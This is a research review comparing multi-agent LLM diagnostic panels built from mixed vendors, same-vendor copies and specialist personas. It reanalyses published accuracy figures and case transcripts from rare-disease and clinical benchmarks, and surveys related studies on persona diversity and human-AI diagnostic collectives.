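Yuan and colleagues tested whether mixing vendors helps when panel members read one another's answers and revise their own, an interaction that error statistics for separate models don't measure. Between September and December 2025, they ran the same diagnostic discussion with different sets of models and compared the final lists of diagnoses.

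### One protocol, seven setups

The teams followed the MAC protocol, with three doctor agents and a supervisor. Each of the three models (o4-mini, Gemini and Claude) first answered every case alone. Three copies of each model then worked as a same-vendor team, and finally one copy of each worked as the mixed team. The supervisor ran on o4-mini in all four teams.

For the rare-disease cases, the supervisor chairs the panel and is also prompted to act as a specialist in rare diseases, challenge the doctors' diagnoses, and continue the discussion while any disagreement remains. The final list has ten diagnoses for RareBench and five for DiagnosisArena.

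The doctor agents' prompt for RareBench likewise makes each one a specialist in rare diseases. All members of every team therefore had the same persona, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a geneticist, a cardiologist and a neurologist all running on Gemini would have done as well as a team of models from three vendors. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some same-vendor teams did badly because they lacked the variety that different roles provide. If so, their comparison overstates the advantage of a mixed-vendor team over an ordinary role-based panel, but they did not test this.

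The four teams had the same number of agents and the same turn limit, so comparisons between them are roughly fair in terms of computation. A single model gave only one answer, and the study had no repeated-sampling control, so comparisons between a team and a single model don't account for the team's extra computation.

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) included such a control for a diagnostic panel of five specialist personas running on the same model. The panel raised recall by 4 to 12 percentage points on every model except the smallest. Coburn and colleagues report that 35 samples per case from Qwen-2.5-32B did not reproduce the gain. But the two methods also combine answers differently. The panel collects every specialist's suggestions in a master list and ends with a round for dangerous diagnoses it may have missed, while a majority vote over samples tends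 to drop a diagnosis that few of them contain. This difference may explain part of the panel's advantage in recall.

### Results in numbers of cases

The table converts the percentages that Yuan and colleagues published into cases. In each cell, the first number counts the cases in which the correct diagnosis came first, and the second counts those in which it appeared anywhere on the list. (The LIRICAL percentages fit 367 cases, although the paper gives 370.)

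| Setup | MME (40) | HMS (88) | LIRICAL (367) | DiagnosisArena (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 4 / 11 | 38 / 67 | 105 / 178 | 53 / 76 |
| Gemini alone | 12 / 19 | 42 / 62 | 133 / 198 | 33 / 52 |
| Claude alone | 1 / 17 | 35 / 66 | 108 / 192 | 32 / 49 |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 6 / 14 | 42 / 68 | 111 / 174 | 59 / 79 |
| Three Gemini doctors | 14 / 19 | 38 / 52 | 124 / 187 | 56 / 73 |
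| Three Claude doctors | 14 / 23 | 38 / 64 | 117 / 193 | 54 / 75 |
| Mixed team | 16 / 26 | 45 / 68 | 131 / 210 | 60 / 81 |

On MME, the mixed team ranked the correct diagnosis first in 16 of 40 cases (40%), compared with 14 (35%) for each of the Gemini and Claude teams. On DiagnosisArena, it did so in 60 of 165 cases (36.4%), one more than the o4-mini team (35.8%). It beat the best same-vendor team by three cases on HMS and seven on LIRICAL. However, Gemini working alone did better than any team on LIRICAL, ranking the correct diagnosis first in 133 cases, compared with 131 for the mixed team.

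The mixed team has a practical advantage that these narrow leads do not show. The best same-vendor team changes from one dataset to the next, and a hospital would have to choose its models before knowing which one suits its patients. Over all four datasets, the mixed team ranked the correct diagnosis first in 252 of 660 cases, the Gemini team in 232, the Claude team in 223 and the o4-mini team in 218. Yuan and colleagues treated the three models as roughly equal on the basis of preliminary tests, but the results for single models do not support this. When the models worked alone on DiagnosisArena, o4-mini got 53 cases right and the other two got 33 and 32.

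Mixing vendors helped more with listing the right disease than with ranking it first. Across the three RareBench subsets, the mixed team included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 304 of 495 cases, compared with 280 for the Claude team and 279 for Gemini alone, both about five percentage points lower. This fits the idea that the models contribute different candidates. A list of plausible diseases is more useful to a doctor who can order tests to choose between them than to one who wants a single answer.

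The paper's combined RareBench scores for first-choice diagnoses do not match its subset tables. The published scores are 39.3% for the mixed team and 31.8% for o4-mini alone, but pooling the subset counts gives 38.8% and 29.7%. Weighting the three subsets equally does not reproduce the published scores either. With the pooled counts, the mixed team's lead over Gemini alone shrinks from 1.7 percentage points to 1.0, or five cases, while its lead over the best same-vendor team grows from 2.7 points to 3.2.

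Yuan and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. Because all setups answered the same cases, a test comparing two of them would count only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong. On MME, the mixed team's first choice was correct in two more cases than its rival's. That lead would have a *p*-value of 0.5 even if the rival got no case right that the mixed team missed. The one-case lead on DiagnosisArena is no evidence of a difference. The teams ran at a temperature of 1.0, so running them again could reverse either result.

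### Three ways of deciding what counts as correct

The main judge, o4-mini, also served as the supervisor and one of the doctors. If it gives higher scores to its own wording, every team should benefit, because the o4-mini supervisor wrote all their final lists. Gemini and Claude would be at a disadvantage only when working alone. This bias is therefore less likely to distort the comparison between teams than the comparison between a team and a single model.

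Yuan and colleagues used BioLORD, an embedding model for medical terms, as a second judge. It matches each proposed diagnosis to the nearest disease name in standard catalogues, and the answer counts as correct if that disease has the same code as the reference. BioLORD is much stricter about names than o4-mini, and accepted only 55 of Gemini's first choices on LIRICAL, compared with o4-mini's 133. This is partly because the models often named a disease by its gene while the reference described its symptoms.

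The mixed team now had the most correct first choices on every RareBench subset. It had 12 on MME to the Claude team's 11, and 42 on HMS to 41 for both Gemini alone and the o4-mini team. On LIRICAL it had 60 to Gemini's 55, reversing the one result that had favoured a single model. Because two very different judges agreed, o4-mini's preferences are less likely to have produced the mixed team's lead.

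The mixed team's advantage was less consistent in longer lists. On HMS, BioLORD found the correct diagnosis in the mixed team's top ten in 63 cases, compared with 66 for the o4-mini team and 65 each for o4-mini and Claude alone. Yuan and colleagues report that the mixed team had the highest top-three recall on all subsets, but it tied with Gemini alone on MME and with o4-mini alone on HMS.

For all seven setups, the physician who reviewed HMS accepted some answers that were more specific than the reference. According to Yuan and colleagues, discussion often pushes agents towards such answers, so accepting them may have raised the teams' scores more than the single models' scores. The paper does not say whether the physician knew which setup had produced each list. Nobody reviewed the other three datasets in this way, although the same problem with specific answers probably affects them too.

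### What the overlap analysis measures

Yuan and colleagues explain the mixed team's results by complementary knowledge, meaning that each vendor's model recognises some diseases that the others miss. To test this, they compared the mixed team with a baseline and counted the cases where only the mixed team listed the correct diagnosis (rescues) and those where only the baseline did (losses). They found more rescues than losses on all four datasets.

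That result restates the recall scores, because any system with more correct cases must have more rescues than losses. The same is true of the sign of their main measure, which they call Δ Coverage. Suppose the baseline gets *S* cases right, the mixed team gets *M* right, and *B* of these are the same cases. Then

Δ Coverage = *B*/*S* − *B*/*M*.

If the systems share any correct cases, this is positive whenever *M* is larger than *S*. On HMS it is zero against the o4-mini team because each team listed the correct diagnosis in 68 cases. Yuan and colleagues say the positive values confirm that correlated failures limit same-vendor teams, but the values would also be positive if the mixed team were better for some other reason.

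The size of the overlap is more informative. For MME, the appendix gives the Jaccard overlap between each pair of same-vendor teams. This overlap and the number of cases each team got right determine how often both teams failed on the same case. An error in this table means the team's final ten diagnoses did not include the correct one.

| Pair of teams | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | Error correlation |
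|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and Gemini | 7 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini and Claude | 7 | 7 | 16 | 10 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 18 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 0.72 |

These numbers support the argument better than Δ Coverage does. The o4-mini team's errors were almost unrelated to those of the other two teams, even though the same supervisor model wrote all three teams' lists. The o4-mini team was much weaker overall than the Claude team but found seven diagnoses that the Claude team missed. The Gemini and Claude teams failed on nearly the same cases. Their error correlation is higher than that of any two oncology personas in the Tübingen study, so using models from two vendors does not guarantee independent errors.

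The estimates are rough because the 40 MME cases cover only 17 diseases. If one model recognises a disease that appears in several cases, that can shift all three correlations. The shared supervisor may also have made the Gemini and Claude teams more alike. When the two models worked alone, the correlation between their errors was about 0.50.

At least one of the three same-vendor teams listed the correct diagnosis in 30 or 31 of the 40 cases, while the mixed team did so in 26. The mixed team therefore captured much, but not all, of the available knowledge in one discussion instead of three. The highest Δ Coverage on MME, 33.0%, shows this. It is consistent with a comparison in which the mixed team correctly diagnosed 16 cases that the o4-mini team missed, and missed four of the 14 that the o4-mini team had right.

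This makes another of the paper's claims look too strong. Yuan and colleagues write that on MME the mixed team rescued 22.5% of cases compared with the strongest single model and lost none. The mixed team scored 65.0%, so with no losses the baseline must have scored 65.0% − 22.5% = 42.5%. Gemini, the strongest single model, scored 47.5% for the top ten, while Claude scored 42.5%, so the figures fit Claude as the baseline. Gemini alone was right in six cases that Claude missed, and the mixed team could have lost some of those.

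On the other datasets, Yuan and colleagues put the losses at 6.8% to 14.1% of cases. The higher figure fits only LIRICAL, where it means about 52 lost diagnoses. The mixed team's net gain there was 12 cases over Gemini alone and 17 over the best same-vendor team, so it must have rescued about 64 or 69 cases, depending on the baseline. These gains have *p*-values of about 0.27 and 0.12. Across all three RareBench subsets, the mixed team's lead of 24 cases over the Claude team would have a *p*-value of about 0.06 if the two teams' results differed as often as on LIRICAL, and about 0.03 if they differed in a quarter of cases. The advantage in the top ten is the strongest result in the main comparison, but its statistical significance is borderline.

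Correlated errors also don't fully explain why some same-vendor teams did worse than their own model working alone. Gemini alone listed the correct diagnosis in 62 HMS cases, while a team of three Gemini doctors did so in only 52. If the members only made the same mistakes, a team should do about as well as one member. For the team to do worse, the doctors or the supervisor must drop correct diagnoses during the discussion.

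### A diagnosis recovered

Yuan and colleagues trace two cases turn by turn. In the first, MME-14, the agents received three findings: Pierre Robin sequence (a small lower jaw with a tongue that falls backwards, often with a cleft palate), a high palate, and an abnormally shaped chest. The correct diagnosis was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that combines Pierre Robin sequence with gaps in the ribs.

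In the mixed team, the o4-mini agent spoke first and left the syndrome off its list. The Gemini agent added it in third place because it explains both the jaw and the chest findings, and the Claude agent kept it there. The supervisor then grouped the candidates by how closely each is tied to a chest defect and named this syndrome first in the top group. In its second turn, the o4-mini agent put the syndrome at the top of its list, where it stayed.

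The same-vendor o4-mini team did not list the syndrome in any round. Gemini and Claude had each ranked it seventh when working alone, and their same-vendor teams ranked it third and sixth at the end. Mixing vendors therefore corrected o4-mini's omission and improved the ranking, but it did not produce a diagnosis that all the models had missed on their own.

The transcript also contains an error that the score does not reflect. After the syndrome had reached first place, the Gemini agent described "multiple posterior rib gaps" and a "crab-like" chest as new findings in this patient, but the prompt had mentioned only an abnormal chest. Both details came from earlier in the discussion, when the Gemini agent had given rib gaps as a typical sign of the syndrome and the o4-mini agent had given a crab-like chest as a sign of a different disease.

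The Claude agent then treated the supposed findings as decisive, and the o4-mini supervisor cited the rib gaps as a reason for the final diagnosis. The paper's summary of the case mentions rib gaps or defects, so part of the description may have been true of the patient. But three models from different companies accepted evidence that none of them had received. A judge that checks only the list of diagnoses would mark this case as a complete success, even though the explanation would lead a doctor to believe that someone had seen the gaps on an X-ray.

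### A correct diagnosis lost

The patient in HMS-12 had stretch marks, high levels of uric acid and blood fats, traces of blood in the urine, and damaged, poorly filtering kidneys. The reference diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a disease that scars the kidney's filters. Working alone, o4-mini ranked it first, while Gemini and Claude missed it. The same-vendor o4-mini team kept it first in every round.

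At the start of the mixed team's discussion, the o4-mini agent listed the correct diagnosis first. The Gemini agent moved it down to sixth, and the Claude agent left it out. Both preferred hormonal and metabolic explanations, such as Cushing's syndrome and lipodystrophy (an abnormal loss of fat tissue), which also account for the stretch marks and blood fats. In its second turn, the o4-mini agent dropped the correct answer too. The final list began with two forms of lipodystrophy and did not include the kidney disease.

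Even a simple points system applied to the first three lists would have kept the diagnosis in the top ten. With points running from ten for first place down to one for tenth, it would have scored 15. The three lists carry 55 points each, which leaves 150 for all other diseases, so at most nine of them could have scored higher. Discussion removed a diagnosis that two of the three agents had listed. The same-vendor Gemini team also dropped the diagnosis, which was fourth in its first round and absent from then on. This can happen to any team whose members defer to one another, whether or not they come from different vendors.

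Yuan and colleagues conclude that a mixed team needs a supervisor that can protect a correct minority view, and they recommend warning users when the agents strongly disagree. But a supervisor cannot protect every minority view, since most lone suggestions are probably wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing which ones to protect, using three debaters that differ in both vendor and persona. Each debater must state whether it changed its answer and why, and a later stage uses these records in cases that end in a two-to-one vote. That stage would come too late in HMS-12, because by the end no agent still defended the correct answer.

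### The supervisor as a fourth diagnostician

Every team in the main comparison had an o4-mini supervisor, so only the o4-mini team used a single vendor. The teams of Gemini or Claude doctors were already partly mixed. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33 cases, but three Gemini doctors with an o4-mini supervisor did so in 56. Claude alone did so in 32 cases, and three Claude doctors with the same supervisor did so in 54. Both team scores are close to the 53 cases that o4-mini got right alone, so the supervisor may have supplied many of the correct diagnoses, though discussion could also have helped.

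Yuan and colleagues tested other supervisors only on MME. The table shows in how many of 40 cases each combination ranked the correct diagnosis first and, after the slash, in the top ten.

| Doctor agents | o4-mini supervisor | Gemini supervisor | Claude supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three o4-mini | 6 / 14 | 13 / 22 | 9 / 21 |
| Three Gemini | 14 / 19 | 13 / 20 | 11 / 16 |
| Three Claude | 14 / 23 | 13 / 20 | 11 / 18 |
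| One of each | 16 / 26 | 16 / 23 | 17 / 23 |

Replacing the o4-mini supervisor with Gemini raised the o4-mini doctors' correct first choices from 6 (15%) to 13 (32.5%). Since Gemini alone got 12 right, the team's answers may be little more than Gemini's own. The increase is larger than any difference between doctor teams under a Gemini supervisor. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the gains come from the doctor agents and not from the abilities of the model that combines their answers.

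The same table nevertheless contains better evidence for mixing vendors than the main comparison does. The mixed doctors did best under all three supervisors, by two, three and six first choices. Scores also rise with each additional vendor when the twelve combinations are grouped by how many vendors they include.

| Composition of the team | Combinations | Average ranked first | Average in top ten |
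|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor throughout | 3 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| Supervisor from a second vendor | 6 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| Doctors from three vendors | 3 | 16.3 | 24.0 |

Each of the three models fills the same share of doctor and supervisor places in every row, so the differences cannot come from giving the best model more places. On this subset, the main comparison therefore understated the advantage of mixing, because its teams were only partly mixed. The best team with a single vendor throughout (all Gemini) ranked the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases, three or four fewer than the teams with mixed doctors. But all twelve combinations answered the same 40 cases, so averaging them does not broaden the sample beyond 17 diseases.

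In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested the effect of changing only the model that writes the final answer. They saved the messages of a panel that ran entirely on Qwen3-32B, then had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer from the same messages. On medical exam questions, the share of claims in the explanation that contradicted reference texts fell from 9.3% to 4.3%, and the share with no support in those texts fell from 16.7% to 11.2%. In answers about patients' discharge notes, contradictions of the notes fell from 4.2% to 2.3%.

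Jang and colleagues measured unsupported reasoning, not missed diagnoses, but their result shows how much the last model can affect the output when the members' contributions stay fixed. It also suggests a test that would cost less to run than Yuan and colleagues' test. Researchers could save a team's discussion and have several models write the final list from it. This would separate what a supervisor contributes by writing the list from what it contributes by steering the doctors.

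### Other medical discussions among different models

Research on medical panels has tended to treat personas and mixed models as separate approaches. *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making* (2025) divides existing systems into role-playing and debate among several models. In the debate systems, each model works out its own answer before criticising the others'. In MAC, by contrast, only the first doctor agent answers without seeing a colleague's list. In MME-14, for example, the Claude agent's first list had the same top three as the Gemini agent's. Independent first answers would have shown whether Claude would have chosen the same three without seeing Gemini's list.

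*Model confrontation and collaboration* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar debate, in which different models criticise one another and reflect on their own reasoning over several rounds. The system scored 92.6% on MedQA and 84.8% on PubMedQA. In simulated conversations where it had to take a history and make a diagnosis, its first choice was correct in 80% of cases. Physicians and laypeople rated its long written answers above those of each individual model and of Med-PaLM 2, Google's earlier medical model.

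In a conversation, unlike a written case, panel members can influence what the patient is asked. If one model raises a disease the others have overlooked, its question about an unmentioned symptom can give the whole panel new evidence. But beating each individual model shows only that the full procedure works. Attributing the gain to the mixture of models would require comparing the panel with an equally long debate among copies of the best model.

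In a smaller study of multiple-choice questions, *Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering*, Shang, Chang and Yang (2025) had three different models exchange opinions. All three became more accurate, and their answers became more similar. This similarity is welcome when the models converge on the right answer, but it means researchers can properly measure a panel's diversity only before discussion. The study also found that a model's confidence when facing opposing opinions correlated with its accuracy. A supervisor could use this to decide which minority view to protect, although in HMS-12 the model with the correct answer gave way.

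Mixing vendors can help even when it is done at only one stage of a task. *MedGuards* (2026) uses separate agents to detect, locate and correct errors in medical text. When a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent was added at the locating stage to check for agreement, both the locating and correction scores rose. Either the extra agent or the second vendor could explain the gain, and testing a second copy of GPT-4o-mini in the same position would show which mattered.

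## Experiments that vary personas and models separately

Yuan and colleagues varied the vendor without using specialist roles, while the GPT-5 study of cancer cases varied the roles without changing the vendor. A fair comparison of the two effects needs an experiment that varies both vendor and roles on the same questions.

### The two-by-two design

An experiment that varies personas and models separately uses four kinds of panel: one model without personas, one model with personas, several models without personas, and several models with personas. The number of members and the way the panel combines their answers should stay the same across all four. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, testing three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven sets of questions. The table shows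 how often each panel's majority vote was right.

| | No personas | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 65.49% | 66.01% |
| Three models | 71.54% | 76.86% |

Personas raised accuracy by 0.52 percentage points when the whole panel ran on one model and by 5.32 points when it used three. The main effect of personas is the average of the two, 2.9 points. Using three models instead of one added 6.05 points without personas and 10.85 with them, so its main effect is about 8.5 points.

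The interaction is the difference between the two persona gains, 5.32 − 0.52 = 4.8 points. An interaction of zero would mean that personas add the same amount whichever models the panel uses. A negative interaction would mean that personas and different models partly replace each other, perhaps because they correct the same errors. The main effect of personas, 2.9 points, is the average of the two gains, so it can be misleading when the interaction is this large. A developer with only one model should expect personas to add about half a point.

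Each figure in the table is the best result among panels of 2 to 16 members, so the four panels may differ in size and each score partly reflects some luck. The one-model scores are averages over the three models, which is fairer than using a single model as the baseline, but a mixed panel that simply followed its best member would still beat that average. Motger and colleagues raise the same concern about mixed-model debates in general, where a gain may come from more capable members.

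Yang and colleagues also measured how much the members' texts differed, using a measure called *K** that is based on the similarities between the texts' embeddings. *K** equals 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and rises to the number of texts if they are unrelated. For example, two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 texts. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas alone raised *K** from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Different models alone raised *K** less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy more, to 83.8%. As with the Tübingen tumour board cases, personas changed the text more than they changed which answers were right.

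One of the seven tests used professional medicine questions from MMLU. In a separate comparison, every panel drew on all three models and only the variety of personas changed. On the medical questions, varied personas raised the accuracy of the vote by an average of 1.5 points across five panel sizes, or about four of the 272 questions. The average gains on the other six tests ranged from 2.7 to 11.3 points. When the members debated before voting, the average gain on the medical questions was 0.1 points.

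### Debates among small and large models

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, repeated the four-way comparison with panels of three agents that debated for up to three rounds. The mixed panel of small models combined Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-8B, and the mixed panel of large models combined DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one-model panels used Qwen3-8B as the small model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the large one.

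| Test | Neither | Personas only | Models only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | | |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.3% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with harder numbers) | 60.0% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.5% | 90.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 40.0% | 40.7% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| **Large models** | | | | |
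| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 53.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 21.0% | 23.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| MedXpertQA (clinical medicine) | 30.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.0% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Averaged over the four tests in each group, the main effect of personas is 1.4 points for small models and 3.0 for large ones, compared with 7.4 and 15.4 points for mixing models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from model differences and that personas add little.

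The medical test shows the same order but a smaller gap. Personas added five points on one model and one point in the mixed panel. Mixing models added eight points without personas and four with them. The test had only 100 questions, so the five-question gain from personas would have a *p*-value of 0.06 even if they turned no correct answers into wrong ones. The eight-question gain from mixing models would be significant only if mixing turned no more than two correct answers into wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also ran the comparison with their own debate method, in which a trained controller decides which other agents' answers each agent reads. The medical scores were then 37% with neither change, 40% with personas, 42% with mixed models and 45% with both, so personas added three points and mixing models added five.

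These figures probably overstate the benefit of variety among models, because the mixed panels may have contained better models. Wu and colleagues do not report separate scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 is much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at competition maths, adding it would raise the AIME score even if the two models' errors were closely correlated.

In another of their experiments, a panel of three copies of Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with the same personas scored 54% on MedXpertQA, 19 points above the Claude panel with personas and 15 above the mixed panel with personas. For these medical questions, replacing Claude with Gemini helped far more than mixing three models.

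The personas represented styles of thinking rather than professions. On all the non-mathematical tests, including the medical one, the three agents were a fact-checker who prefers established knowledge, a reasoner who eliminates wrong options, and a careful reader who looks for traps in the wording. Wu and colleagues took these personas from Yang and colleagues. The careful-reader prompt may help a model notice the word "except" in an exam question, but it doesn't point the model towards any field of medicine.

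The four-way comparison has no repeated-sampling control, but the study's main experiments allow a rough comparison with repeated sampling on health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With Qwen3-8B, a vote among the three personas was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a vote over 16 runs of a single persona (averaged over the three). With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 73.0% and 73.5%. Using different personas therefore seems to have helped Qwen3-8B but not GPT-4o-mini. Neither comparison includes runs without a persona.

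### A test of increasing persona variety

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared each kind of diversity with repeated sampling. It used 23 open models from eleven vendor families, most with no more than 35 billion weights. The tests covered arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge (MMLU), common sense and short biographies of computer scientists, but none was dedicated to medicine.

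Of the 100 personas written for the study, 50 were moderate, such as a "meticulous analyst", and 50 were extreme. Every team in the reported results used only extreme personas. Many of these have professions, including a forensic pathologist and a child psychologist, but they are caricatures with little connection to the questions. The neuropharmacologist, for example, analyses all input as patterns of reward and aversion chemicals. Others include a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles and cryptic remarks.

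For each model, Ferreira and colleagues chose the teams of three, five and seven personas that differed most from one another. They converted each persona's description into an embedding using the model itself, put the cosine similarities between the embeddings in a matrix *S*, and scored a team by the determinant of *S*. If every pair in a team of three has similarity *s*, the determinant is

1 − 3*s*² + 2*s*³.

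This is 0.03 for *s* = 0.9 and 0.50 for *s* = 0.5, so a higher score means more varied personas.

A team of three that debates for three rounds produces nine answers, so the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows average accuracy across the 23 models on the three tests where the models had room to improve.

| Test | One answer | Debate without personas | Debate with varied personas | Vote over nine answers |
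|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 80.6% |

The varied personas made debate less accurate on all three tests and never beat repeated sampling. Ferreira and colleagues wanted to find out whether the variety itself was harmful, so they ranked all 19,600 possible teams of three for each model by how similar their personas were and tested eleven, from the most similar to the most different.

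The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points in school maths, 4.2 in general knowledge and 7.3 in common sense compared with debate without personas. From the most similar team to the most different, accuracy was flat or rose slightly, with a gain of 2.9 points in general knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that using personas at all lowers accuracy, and that varying them recovers part of the loss.

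Their most important result for panels is that more varied personas did not make the members disagree more. Within each model and test, the correlation between a team's rank for persona variety and the disagreement among its first answers averaged −0.01. Developers who choose very different job titles may therefore vary the instructions greatly without getting more varied answers.

The comparison has a small flaw, because the agents with personas ran at a temperature of 1.0 and those without personas ran at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. This difference is unlikely to explain the loss, since spreading the temperatures changed accuracy by no more than 0.41 points on average in a separate test of repeated sampling. Varying the temperature, the easiest way to add diversity, brought no measurable benefit in that test.

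To test model diversity, Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models. A team could include two generations of models from one vendor, such as Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but not two models from the same generation. The teams' debates were right 88.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate was also slightly less accurate than voting on a second set of questions. Accuracy mainly followed the members' ability, from 93.7% for teams of three strong models to 75.6% for teams of three weak ones.

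Mixing weaker models could still help. In 19 of the 320 combinations of team and test, debate beat a single answer from the team's best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for a vote over the same models. Part of the gain probably came from having nine answers instead of one, since repeated sampling from one model added seven to eight points on general knowledge and common sense. Comparing the mixed vote with nine answers from the best member would show how much the other models contributed.

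Ferreira and colleagues never gave personas to the teams of different models, so their study can't measure how personas and model diversity interact. Yang and colleagues found nearly all of the benefit of personas when mixed teams used them. The three studies agree more closely about personas on a single model, where the effects on the average test score range from a loss of a few points to a gain of about four. The largest gain, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has no control for repeated sampling.

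### How far the results apply to medicine

There seems to be no medical study that varies specialist roles and model vendors independently, although a limited search could have missed one. *MMedAgent-RL* (2025) comes close by comparing different models in the specialist positions of a panel that answers questions about medical images. Three copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 73.0% over five tests. Two copies of o3 with the medical model HuatuoGPT averaged 71.3%, and three copies of GPT-4o averaged 70.9%. The best team used only one model, although the paper presents the mixed team as evidence for diversity. The comparison also has no panel without specialist roles, so it cannot show what the roles contributed.

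The general results apply most directly to medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues found that *K** predicted accuracy well on reasoning tests but poorly on knowledge tests. Varied personas helped least on their medical questions, which fits this pattern. A persona cannot supply a fact the model never learned, but another vendor's model may have learned it. A cardiologist persona might still improve recall more than a fact-checker persona, but none of the three studies tested this. The closest evidence comes from MedAgents, where panels with different specialties did slightly better than panels with identical ones, on an old model.

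The four-way comparisons all used questions with a fixed answer, so their results are less certain to apply to open-ended diagnosis. A list of ten possible diseases can keep a suggestion that would lose a vote, so a persona that makes a model mention more diseases may help even if it doesn't improve the first choice. Coburn and colleagues' five-specialist panel raised recall using a single model, which gives this possibility some support.

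The biography test in Ferreira and colleagues' study is the nearest general equivalent. The share of verifiable claims that were correct fell from 55.6% without personas to 51.8% with them. But the loss was significant only with the Google judge, not with either OpenAI judge. The test also measured precision, which falls when an agent adds wrong claims, whereas a diagnostic list's recall can rise when suggestions are added.

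Model size also limits the comparison, because medical panels often use much larger models than Yang and colleagues or Ferreira and colleagues tested. In the Ferreira study, personas reduced accuracy less in stronger models. The largest model, Llama-4-Scout, scored 87% on general knowledge with varied personas and 83% with repeated sampling, although a four-question lead on one model is weak evidence. Results on GPQA Diamond, the only test that Wu and colleagues gave to both small and large models, also suggest that mixing models has less of an advantage over personas when the models are larger. Mixing models without personas added 17.3 points for the small models and eight for the large ones, while personas alone added 0.7 and two points.

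Different models therefore probably also help more than thinking-style personas on medical exam questions, provided the added models are about as accurate as the original. The size of the advantage is unknown. In open-ended diagnosis, it is unclear whether different models or specialist personas help more.

A medical version of the experiment could use three models of similar accuracy and three specialties relevant to each case. In the mixed panels, each model would play each specialty equally often, so that no role always went to the best model. Each model would also fill its own one-model panels. In the panels without personas, every member would have the neutral role of doctor.

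Such an experiment would also need far more cases than the 100 in the MedXpertQA sample. Suppose changing the personas or models alters whether the panel is right in 15% of cases. A comparison of two panels would then need about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain at the 5% significance level. Detecting a main effect of that size would take about 650 cases, because it averages two comparisons, while detecting an interaction of that size would take about 2,600. MedQA's 1,273 test questions would be enough for the main effects but not for the interaction.

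## Votes across vendors and the effect of weaker members

Adding a model from another vendor changes both the variety of a panel's answers and its members' average accuracy. When members answer separately and a fixed formula combines their answers, researchers can score every possible panel without rerunning any model. This makes it easier to see when a weaker member helps or harms the panel.

### Five models and 40,000 answers from physicians

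In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit cases and diagnose one another's. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from different companies: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Each model listed five diagnoses for each case, and the researchers scored all 26 combinations of two or more models.

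Doctors and models may call one disease by several names, so a program first matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis in place *r* on a member's list earned 1/*r* points, multiplied by that member's weight, and the program ranked the diseases by their total points. For example, one model might rank pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, while another ranks pneumonia second, a third ranks it third, and neither of them lists embolism. With equal weights, pneumonia wins by 1.33 points to 1. If the first model has twice the weight of the others, embolism wins by 2 points to 1.83.

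The program learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. The weights reward correct answers that other members missed. Every member starts with a weight of 1. When the measure is whether the correct diagnosis is on the list, each case a member gets right raises its weight by the share of members that got the case wrong. A member that is the only one of five to get a case right gains 0.8, and no member gains anything from a case that all five get right.

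The combined list from all five models included the correct diagnosis in its top five clearly more often than any single model's list did, both overall and in each of the five most common specialties. When only the first-ranked diagnosis counted, the combined list beat four of the models and about matched the best one. The study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), had reported the combined list as slightly worse than the best model on this measure.

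A list of five diagnoses has room for diseases that the best model missed, but weaker models can push the best model's choice out of first place.

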